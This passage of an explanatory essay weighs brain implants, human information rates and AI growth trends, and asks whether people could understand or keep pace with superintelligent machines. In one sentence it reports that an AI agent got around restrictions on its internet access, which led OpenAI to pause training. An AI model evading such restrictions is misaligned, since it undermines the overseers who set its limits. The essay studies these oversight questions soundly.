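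His company, Paradromics, still wants very fast hardware. It says it aims to restore experience as well as function, and that electrodes inside the cortex give access to the highest data rates. It is developing an implant that uses such electrodes, so it has an interest in the answer, but wanting fast hardware is compatible with the view that human thought is slow. A prosthetic arm that moves naturally has to follow fast, unconscious signals as well as the slow decision to pick up a cup. Jiang also argues that a decoder may need a rich recording to find even a slow signal among noisy ones. Paradromics (2026) reports that its device can transmit more than 200 bits per second, about 20 times the typist's rate, but this figure measures the hardware's capacity, not how fast anyone has communicated through it.

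### Thoughts that never come out

A harder objection is that the survey measures only what people eventually do. If someone had a hundred ideas per second and reported one, the measurements would show only one.

Zheng and Meister also estimate the speed of thinking that involves almost no movement, using the game Twenty Questions. A player has a few seconds to think of something, which the others can usually identify with 20 yes-or-no questions. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or 10 bits per second at most. But this estimate includes only the player's final choice, not other things the player may have considered and rejected.

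The memory contests are better evidence, because a contestant with a fast hidden stream of thought would have every reason to use it. The Speed Cards record is weaker evidence than the binary record. It is about a quarter of a second per card, which is roughly how long the eyes rest on one spot during reading, so the eyes, or the hands that turn the cards, might have set the pace. In the binary record, the delay came after the eyes and before the hand, since people can read far more than five digits per second. Memorising limited that contestant's speed, but a limit on memorising need not be the same as a limit on having ideas.

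The measure also leaves out the work behind each bit. A mathematician may spend a year on a conjecture and end up with a one-bit answer. "The pace of thought" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the rate reported in the survey, which is closer to the rate at which people make observable choices. That rate is the relevant one for an exchange with a machine, unless the machine could also use the unfinished work.

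### Jiang's three levels

Jiang, in his paper of July 2026, starts from that possibility. He separates three things that accounts of "bandwidth" tend to run together:

- what a device can record or stimulate;
- which brain states a decoder can tell apart, or a stimulator can produce;
- what a person can recognise, confirm and express as their own, or take in and use.

Each level supports the next, but he expects them to grow at different rates. A better device helps a great deal at first, because it bypasses a damaged nerve, saves effort, or predicts the intended word so the user makes fewer selections.

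A simple sum shows why the returns would then diminish. Suppose the time to send a message is

time = choosing + conveying + confirming

and a paralysed woman needs 4 seconds to decide on a sentence, 60 seconds to spell it out with eye movements and 1 second to check it, or 65 seconds in all. An implant that cuts the spelling to 1 second brings the total down to 6 seconds, which makes her almost 11 times faster. A second implant that is a thousand times faster still would bring it down to just over 5 seconds, a further gain of about a fifth. (The times are invented, and in practice people often choose their next words while still saying the last ones.)

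A decoder might pick up a person's emotions, shifts of attention or sense that something has gone wrong without her confirming them. Jiang agrees that such signals would help a machine predict what she will do, but denies that they amount to communication, because people are held responsible in law and ordinary life for what they mean to express, and she may not be willing to stand by a preference that a classifier detects.

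This distinction weakens Musk's claim that people could supply the will that directs the machine more than his claim that an AI could learn what people want. For learning what people want, unconfirmed signals might be very useful, and they could arrive faster than 10 bits per second. The system could learn from a person's brief dismay at a proposed plan, for example, even if the person never put it into words. But if people are supposed to direct the machine, they have to endorse what it acts on, and someone who feels momentary anger at a colleague has not asked for the colleague to be fired.

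Jiang also gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that a much faster stream of intentions exists. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their electrical rhythms have kept similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help explain this, because their contractile proteins are much the same in all mammals and the brain's commands have to reach the muscles in time. A brain that evolved to run a body would then have had no use for plans that changed a thousand times faster than the body could act. This argument is suggestive at best, because stable rhythms might limit how often the brain updates a plan, but they don't show how much information each update contains.

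### The eye as a fast connection

To keep up with a faster system, people also have to take in what it sends back. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this is a poor reason to implant a cable in the brain, because the eye is already a very fast connection and the visual cortex is highly adapted to finding meaning in what the eye receives. Extra data would do little good unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it improved too. The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about screens, which already show people more than they can absorb.

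The survey's numbers fit this view well. The optic nerve can carry around 100 million bits per second, but a reader takes in fewer than 50. Storage doesn't appear to be the obstacle either. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's connections could in principle hold about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much.

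"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" considers whether people might absorb more without noticing, and discusses kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but they only had to learn that edges now fell within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. One example can't rule out other kinds of unconscious learning. A person who picks up an accent or a sense of what a healthy patient looks like may well absorb things that no memory contest would test, but nobody has shown that people learn quickly this way.

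Experience with implants for blindness gives a practical reason to send people less information. A 2020 review found that all patients with camera-driven eye implants remained legally blind. Zheng and Meister think it would work better to have a computer describe the scene aloud, since a blind person crossing a room needs to know where the door and chairs are but not the texture of the carpet. An AI that reports to a human supervisor could select information in the same way, but the supervisor would then depend on it to choose well. Showing the supervisor a whole chart would reduce that dependence by using the eye's spare capacity. The supervisor would still use only a few bits of information but could choose which ones, for example by noticing an odd point that the AI didn't mention and asking about it.

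An implant might avoid the slow step by writing knowledge straight into memory. Jiang thinks this is unrealistic for physical skills, because a pianist's brain activity suits the reach and strength of that pianist's hands, and another person would still have to practise to make it work with their own hands. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and concepts, which would depend on whether engineers could translate them into the recipient's neural format.

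### Telling a limit of thought from a limit of the body

Researchers could test part of this with a variation on an old experiment. In the lamp task from the table, the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and found that they slowed down as he added lamps. For n equally likely lamps, the results roughly follow

reaction time = a + b × log₂ n

Here b is the time each extra bit of choice adds, and a is the time that stays the same however many lamps there are, including the time the finger takes to move. At 5 bits per second, b is 0.2 seconds. Going from two lamps to eight adds two bits, or about 0.4 seconds, even though pressing a key takes no longer.

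Next, an implant would detect the choice and register it without any movement. If the body is the bottleneck, b should shrink, because part of the extra time went into preparing one movement out of many. If choosing is the bottleneck, a should shrink and b should stay the same. The volunteers would have to practise until they stopped improving, because otherwise the researchers would mistake slow learning for slow thought.

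The implant must also be faster than the person, since otherwise the implant limits the speed. To check this, the researchers could have a volunteer memorise a list of random words and then send it as fast as possible. Suppose the list goes through at 100 bits per second, while sentences the volunteer makes up on the spot go through at 10. The implant and the brain's output would then have capacity to spare, and the slow step would be composing the sentences.

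The researchers would need another test to detect a hidden stream of thought, because a person might have many ideas and send only one. They could interrupt the volunteer at random moments and show a list that mixes ideas the decoder had just detected with decoys. If volunteers reliably recognised dozens of ideas from the previous second as their own and rejected the decoys, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the inner brain, and Musk would be right that people think faster than they can communicate. A failure would be harder to interpret, because volunteers might have had the ideas but forgotten them before the list appeared.

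## The view that machines would outgrow any augmented human

Several writers on AI argue that machines would overtake people again after every improvement to the brain, and by a wider margin each time. Suppose Musk is right that people think far faster than they can type, and an implant let them share all their thoughts with a machine. They would catch up with the machine as it was on the day of the operation, but its developers would already be working on a better one.

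### Three versions of the argument

In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom argues that enhanced humans could not keep up with machines, which can ultimately process far more information than a biological cortex "however far enhanced". His book *Superintelligence* gives some of the physical reasons. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, whereas a microprocessor runs about 2 billion cycles. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light can carry them between processors more than two million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Comparing firing rates with processor cycles overstates the machine's advantage, because one cycle achieves very little and billions of neurons work at once, although engineers can also run many processors at once.

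Bostrom even expects enhancement to bring the overtaking forward, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on timing instead. They answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car. But engineers would have a fast car long before they had a fast cyborg horse, even if they started on the horse 20 years earlier, because they can build a car from wheels and an engine without having to work around an animal and keep it alive.

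A person can use an AI, though, whereas a horse can't drive a Model T. Someone connected to an AI through an implant would gain something from each improvement in it, so the pair might not fall behind. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, considers whether enhanced people could keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thinks the enhancements on offer would let them do so for no more than "a few weeks or months", because AI research would keep improving the artificial part while the brain stayed much the same, until the hybrid was in effect an AI system.

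A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a person and an AI start by contributing equally to a hybrid's work, their contributions add up, and the AI's contribution doubles every four months. After n doublings,

human share = 1 / (1 + 2^n)

The person's share falls from a half to a third after four months, a ninth after a year and 1/65 after two years. Shulman's estimate is shorter, presumably because he expects AGI to speed up AI research, but he gives no calculation for it.

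The person may instead do something the AI can't do alone, such as say which of two acceptable plans they would prefer to live with. That would keep the person important however capable the AI became, but the human-AI hybrid would have to wait for each answer while a rival AI went ahead without asking anyone. The hybrid would win only if lacking those answers hurt the rival more than waiting hurt the hybrid, for example if customers refused to deal with a system that had no person in it.

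Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from anatomy. He argues that people could not make use of extra data unless nearly the whole brain were improved. A "whole brain prosthesis" would itself be an AGI, and anyone who could build one could run it outside the skull, without surgery.

### A lower ceiling and slower progress

These arguments combine two claims. The ceiling claim is that a brain could never match the best possible machine, however long people worked on improving the brain. The speed claim is that brains will improve more slowly than machines over the coming years or decades.

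The ceiling claim is hard to dispute for a brain made only of living tissue, but it doesn't establish when machines would overtake such brains. Both could remain far below their physical ceilings for a century, and during that time the ceilings would not determine which was ahead. The claim also has less force against hybrids, because their artificial part has the same ceiling as any other machine. Applying it to hybrids requires Shulman's further point that the human part would become negligible.

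Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on machines improving faster than augmented humans, not on machines having a higher ceiling. They accept that a cyborg horse could match a racing car. The speed of improvement depends on how people organise research as well as on physics. If governments stopped AI research for 50 years and spent the money on neuroscience, brains might improve faster than machines, even though the ceilings would be unchanged.

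### Why it takes so long to improve a brain

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024, more than seven years after Musk founded it. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that supplies evidence for deciding whether to allow sales. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device remains experimental, and that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market. The company did not say how long the trial would run, but AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports that doctors will follow participants for 24 months after surgery. A machine capability that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold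 in that time.

Surgeons also have to operate on one person at a time. A London hospital operated on seven people between October and December 2025, according to UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. At that pace, it would treat 28 people a year.

The pivotal trial is for people with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis. Healthy people who wanted to be cleverer would have less to gain and more to lose. Bostrom's book lists infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes among the risks, and cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Shulman adds that much of the variation in people's mental abilities arises during early brain development, so it may be hard to improve an adult's abilities much.

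AI developers face few of these delays. They can train a new version of a model, test it for a few weeks, and copy it to every machine that runs the old one. If the new version is worse, they can go back to the old one, but a surgeon can't undo damage to a brain.

Some of the delays could get shorter. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink planned to start high-volume production and automate more of its surgery during 2026. Brain surgery can also reach many people once doctors have an accepted treatment. The anonymous tracker BCI Intel (2026) counts only about 100 people with experimental implants in or on the cortex, but more than 200,000 with deep brain stimulators for conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

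The harder problem is that nobody has an enhancement to mass-produce. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* estimates that even if scientists could already make chimpanzees much more intelligent, they would need about 15 years to adapt the method to humans and get it through ethical review and testing. Another began a neuroscience PhD hoping for substantial enhancement within 15 to 30 years, but later revised that to 50 to 75 years. Over the same period, their estimate of the time until AGI fell from 80 to 100 years to between one and five, and they switched to AI safety. These are individuals' guesses, but they show why someone who cares about both fields might stop expecting enhancement to arrive first.

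### Comparing measured growth

Researchers have measured growth in both fields, though not in the same thing.

For AI, the most widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time fall between these two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead give 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for METR's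 stricter horizon, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

The latest part of this trend is the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest model on its chart had already reached at least that. Two months earlier, METR had corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

In neuroscience, the best-known measure is how many neurons researchers can record at once. In *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio (2026) recounts how Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and found that this number had doubled every 7.4 years. In 2011 they predicted that researchers would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio judges that the prediction has largely held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands are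 now routine.

Several people have since found faster growth. In 2021 xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* fitted the data with a method that gives more weight to large recordings, which are mostly recent, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve that allowed growth to accelerate gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, although Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, added newer papers and estimated 5.2 years for electrodes, using recordings made after 1990.

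They also estimated 1.6 years for imaging, which uses a microscope to record neurons that carry a fluorescent indicator. That is far faster, but the estimate doesn't easily apply to implants. Imaging is usually too slow to catch each pulse a neuron fires, and the largest recordings, of about a million neurons, come from mice.

The difference between these rates compounds quickly. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every four months goes through nine doublings, while one that doubles every seven years doesn't get halfway through its first:

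2^(36/4) = 2^9 = 512

2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35

Other estimates of the doubling times give these results:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI time horizon, METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | about 5,000 times |
| AI time horizon, several 2026 readings | about 4 months | 512 times |
| AI time horizon, METR's trend since 2019 | 196 days | about 48 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging (Mineault and colleagues) | 1.6 years | 3.7 times |
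| Neurons recorded by electrodes (Mineault and colleagues) | 5.2 years | 1.5 times |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes (Stevenson and Kording) | 7.4 years | 1.3 times |

Even the slowest AI trend in the table is more than ten times ahead of the fastest neuroscience trend after three years. But dividing 512 by 1.35 does not show that AI gains on the brain by a factor of 380.

A time horizon measures what a system can do, while a count of recorded neurons measures part of a device's bandwidth. Doubling the number of recorded neurons doesn't double a person's intelligence, or even a decoder's performance. Mineault and colleagues find that exponential growth in the number of recorded neurons brings only linear gains in how well a model predicts brain activity. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) also cautions that "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things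 as methods multiplied.

The AI figure is also an imperfect measure, because a system that can do a two-hour task is not twice as intelligent as one that can do a one-hour task, and METR's tasks don't cover everything people do. If a 16-hour horizon grew 512-fold, it would reach 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and nobody has tested a system on tasks anywhere near that long.

The number of people with implants at first doubled about as fast as AI time horizons, but its growth then seems to have slowed. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's compilation of company announcements, gives three people implanted by the end of 2024 and 21 by late January 2026, a doubling time of under five months. By late November the company reported "30+", which implies that the doubling time had lengthened to as much as 19 months. The early growth was fast mainly because it started from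 three people. Implanting more people also doesn't make those who already have implants more capable.

For a fair comparison of how fast augmented people and AI systems improve, researchers would have to test both on the same tasks every year. They can't do that yet, because today's implants restore lost abilities but don't raise anyone above the normal human range.

### Genes and brain emulation

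Two other routes avoid some of the limits of implants, but both look slow.

A contributor to the online discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues that genetic enhancement could produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, using only variation already in the human gene pool. The contributor reasons that intelligence depends on many genetic variants with small effects, and that nobody has inherited the best version of all of them. But the effects might not keep adding up so far outside the normal range, and a child has to grow up before contributing anything. Doctors can't safely edit an embryo's genes for intelligence, and even if they could in 2027, the resulting person wouldn't turn 20 until about 2048. Shulman therefore considers genetic engineering relevant only if AGI is a long way off. A reply in the same discussion accepts that dramatic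 enhancement is possible but doesn't "see how we get the time".

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software. The emulation would have to reproduce the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as it does for the same reasons. If this worked, it would remove most of the causes of slow progress, because developers could copy an emulated person, run them faster and undo changes that went wrong. But relying on emulation would mean accepting much of the argument that machines would outgrow augmented humans, since the human mind would keep up by running on a machine, as in McConaghy's plan but without the gradual transition.

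Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to catch every pulse, not even in a worm with about 300. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see the connections is one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

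The cost of reconstruction has fallen sharply, to around $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing the nearly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost almost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more complicated than a zebrafish larva's. Zanichelli and colleagues give no date for a human emulation. They expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and they want researchers to study small animals to learn how to infer what neurons do from their connections.

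### If AI speeds up brain research

Past growth rates may be a poor guide if AI transforms neuroscience. AI has already helped researchers reconstruct the wiring of brains. Zanichelli and colleagues say the first complete wiring diagram of a worm cost $16,500 per neuron. They say the cost has since fallen to $100 because of faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons through the images. Shulman is pessimistic about implants but thinks an advanced AGI could develop whole brain emulation quickly.

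AI can't speed up every stage of developing an implant equally. If an implant programme would normally take seven years of design and laboratory work and three years of trials, an AI that did the design and laboratory work a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over three. Nearly all of that time would be spent on trials, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients stay well. Regulators might accept shorter trials, particularly if AI could predict side effects reliably, but they would need some evidence that its predictions were right.

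The order of events matters more, because if only an AGI can speed up brain research enough, the enhancements will arrive after the system they were meant to prepare people for. They could still be valuable to people who survived that transition and were on good terms with the AI. For the enhancements to arrive in time, AI would have to become very good at neuroscience while people could still manage it in other respects. This is possible, since a specialised system might be excellent at tracing neurons but capable of little else.

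### If AI slows down

Progress in AI might also slow, either on its own or because people slow it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. If the panel is right, an embryo edited in 2027 could be a young adult by then. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

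OpenAI deliberately slowed its AI training in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the pace of frontier AI development needed to be managed, but Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

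These pauses were very short by the standards of brain research. Even if every company had stopped all progress for two weeks, the delay would have been little more than a tenth of one doubling, at a doubling time of four months. In 2023, a commenter on "We have to Upgrade" thought the world would need a delay of about 20 years. In that time, the number of neurons that electrodes can record would grow about sevenfold at the seven-year rate, or 14-fold at Mineault and colleagues' rate. According to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), researchers are still orders of magnitude away from recording a sizeable part of a mammal's brain. A 20-year delay would therefore help most if neuroscience also sped up or genetic enhancement worked.

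A slowdown in AI research weakens the speed claim but not the ceiling claim. Once research resumed, machines could still outgrow people, however much people had improved in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They want governments to halt AI research, and they support human augmentation because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, not because augmented people would outpace machines after the halt ended.

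### Aiming for better decisions

Bostrom and Shulman also think augmentation could be useful even if augmented humans don't match machines. If people will eventually hand control to more capable systems, it would help to have wiser people design those systems and decide when to switch them on. Bostrom suggests combining genetic engineering with better institutions, and thinks the benefit would on balance outweigh the disadvantage of reaching machine intelligence somewhat earlier.

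His own point about smarter computer scientists makes that balance delicate. If enhancement made everyone working on AI capabilities and AI safety 20 per cent more productive, the safety researchers would get 20 per cent more done each year but would have correspondingly less time before AGI arrived, so they would finish the same amount of work. Enhancement would help only if it did more than speed everyone up, for example if it let researchers solve safety problems that are beyond anyone alive today, or gave political leaders better judgement about when to stop.

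This use still has a deadline, because Shulman expects enhancement to help only if it is available at scale before AGI. But it demands much less than keeping pace indefinitely, and some versions don't require anyone to become smarter. Shulman suggests that a brain-computer interface might let the leaders of the United States and China verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty. The device would need to detect reliably whether a few people were telling the truth, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

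## Two views on whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

Even if machines become more capable than people, people may still be able to understand them, much as a chess coach can follow the games of a student who now beats her. Some writers doubt this and compare people facing a superintelligence to dogs facing people. Others think the comparison fails because people, unlike dogs, can follow any chain of reasoning given enough time and paper.

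### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had already felt its effects, because those who tried to extrapolate technology seriously kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

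Vinge drew Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality two decades before Bostrom's book, under the names "weak superhumanity" and "strong superhumanity". He asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expects it wouldn't, and he thinks strong superhumanity would differ from us just as profoundly. But he admits he has "only analogies" for what would follow the Singularity.

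Vinge's forecasts are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his claim, that people can know nothing about such minds. His essay predicts that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. In an email-list debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge put his point more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also told his critics that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he had no decisive argument for it and found a milder view increasingly plausible.

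In the same debate, Hal Finney questioned whether even insects are as helpless as the analogy suggests. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it instinctively treats any large animal as a threat, and that works well enough with people. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about far greater minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts. His point is fair but not very comforting, because a cockroach's instincts help it escape a shoe but also lead it to eat poisoned bait.

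### What people can do that dogs can't

The argument that humans could understand a more capable AI starts from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. A computer that can do this is called universal. Faster parts or more memory let it finish sooner and handle larger problems, but add no new kind of computation. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow Turing's rules too, and so could in principle compute by hand anything an AI computes.

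The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has answered the comparison of humans with dogs by pointing out that people can follow an arbitrary list of rules and dogs can't. On his view, people have crossed a threshold that dogs never did, and a superintelligence would have crossed the same one, with much more speed and memory. This also explains why Vinge's fast dog makes no progress. Extra time does little for a mind that can't build on its own results, whereas a thousand years of human thought produced a great deal of mathematics.

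The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. If someone can't follow an explanation, he says, they lack either computing capacity or knowledge. Notebooks and computers can supply the capacity, and people can learn or invent the missing ideas. He compares belief in a realm beyond human explanation to belief in the supernatural.

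Turing's result doesn't establish all of this, because a person can follow rules without understanding what they achieve. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but writes good replies in Chinese by following a program by hand, without ever learning what they mean. Universality guarantees that people could reproduce a machine's output, but Deutsch's claim also requires that they could form the ideas needed to understand the steps. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that humans "are not general intelligences". Deutsch could accept that about an unaided brain, since his claim allows people any tools they can build.

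Even if a person could understand a greater mind in principle, doing so could take an enormous amount of time. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each word performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions per word. A person who did one of these per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to reproduce a single word. *Re: The Singularity*, a post from the email debates of the 1990s, accepts that people could eventually understand a superintelligence in detail, but compares them to an old processor trying to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day, so their understanding would be out of date.

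Deutsch wouldn't recommend doing the calculations by hand. Engineers understand the pressure in a boiler without tracking individual molecules, because a short law relates pressure to temperature and volume. If similar laws describe the thinking of advanced systems, people could skip nearly all of the 200 billion operations, but we can't infer from universality whether such laws exist.

### Predicting a stronger player

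Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well by making those moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI safety encyclopedia Arbital, applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves to build something that played better than they did. In *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy claims to prove more generally that nobody can predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals.

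Under this rule, people can still predict many of the actions, as anyone can when a chess player has only one legal move. The rule also applies only to unaided people, because someone with a copy of the program can run it to see the next move, without learning why it is a good one.

People can also be surer of a game's outcome than of the moves that lead to it. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would play to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

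Arbital shows how odd this combination is by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, its opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The opponent's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, yet the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move to which the opponent gave a 1 per cent chance, the opponent should suspect that the move is better than it looked, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So people can have well-founded beliefs about a stronger player's success that don't follow from their beliefs about its individual moves.

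All of this depends on knowing what the system is trying to do. If an observer thought Deep Blue was equally likely to be trying to win or to lose, they could only guess the result, even though its skill would make that result nearly certain either way. Chess programmers can write the goal into the program, but developers who train a system on examples have to infer what it has learned to pursue. The more capable the system is, the more damage a mistaken inference does.

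Arbital suggests that people could recognise some of a system's methods without knowing its goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Engineers who approve a more capable successor to an existing system face a similar task. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that they have to judge the successor's design without knowing exactly what it will do.

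### Explanations that are too long or too simple

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs could give. Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020), an article version of the paper, states that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is.

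A bank's AI might refuse a woman a loan after weighing 500 facts about her. The bank tells her that her debts are too high for her income. That is true of most people the system refuses, but she would have got the loan with the same debts if she had lived at her address for two more years, so the short explanation misleads her. A complete one would list all 500 facts and the millions of weights that combine them, but she couldn't use it.

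But an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate. A plumber who says a pipe burst because the water in it froze leaves out the position of every molecule, but the homeowner still learns why it burst. An omission matters only if the missing fact would change the answer to a question someone has, as the address did for the applicant. She needs only the few of the 500 facts that would have changed the decision in her case. Yampolskiy's conclusion about "some" decisions is easy to accept, because people can't accurately explain some of their own decisions either. It would be much more worrying if it held for most of the decisions that matter, but the trade-off alone doesn't show that.

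Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive a stricter limit from physics. Li, a researcher at ByteDance, measures how complicated a change is by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a mind with limited power can process only so many bits in a given time. Li postulates that it can grasp a change as a single step only if

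K ≤ B, where B ≈ P × Δt / (k T ln 2)

Here P is the mind's power supply, Δt is the time available, T is the mind's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. A person could understand an AI's strategy only by breaking it into a chain of steps that each fall within the human B. Li argues that no such chain exists for some strategies. People could check that these strategies worked and memorise them, but could never know why they worked.

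The formula sets the limit far too high. Li assumes the brain uses 20 watts, which at body temperature makes B about 7 × 10^21 bits for each second of thought. A model with ten trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and no decision it makes can be much more complex than the model and its input together. By this measure, a person could take in the entire model, as a single step, tens of millions of times every second, which people obviously can't do. Their actual limit is much tighter than the one set by the physics of erasing bits, and Li's argument would have to be rebuilt from that tighter limit. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second would be a more promising starting point.

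The claim that no chain exists conflicts with Li's own assumption that every intelligent process is a computation of the kind Turing described. Any such computation consists of tiny steps that a schoolchild could follow, so a chain of small enough steps always exists. It may be billions of steps long, though, and the steps may be as meaningless to a person as single multiplications. Li could still defend a weaker conclusion, that some strategies may have no chain that is both short enough to finish and made of ideas people can use. Nobody has shown how common such strategies are. Li's main example is a move in Go that experts first took for a mistake, but those experts later recognised it as decisive.

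### Why a short description may explain nothing

If the trouble with long explanations is their length, then understanding something might just mean finding a short description of it. As the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it, "comprehension is compression". This idea has a sound basis, because anyone who can predict something can describe it more briefly. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of reporting, for each hour of the day, whether it is raining. Someone who knows nothing about the weather has to give 24 yes-or-no answers, or 24 bits. Someone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of continuous rain only has to say when the rain starts. If it all falls within the day, there are 19 possible starting hours, so the report takes log₂ 19 bits, or a little over 4.

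Queloz and Beckmann nevertheless deny that compression is the same as understanding. A stenographer could fit Tycho Brahe's planetary records into a much thinner book by rewriting them in shorthand, but nobody would learn anything new about the planets from it. Kepler's laws are short because Kepler had found how the positions depend on one another. Astronomers can use the laws to work out where a planet will be next year, while the shorthand contains only what Brahe wrote down. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding. A mind that grasps how the parts of a subject are connected will be able to describe it briefly, but a brief description can also be produced without that grasp.

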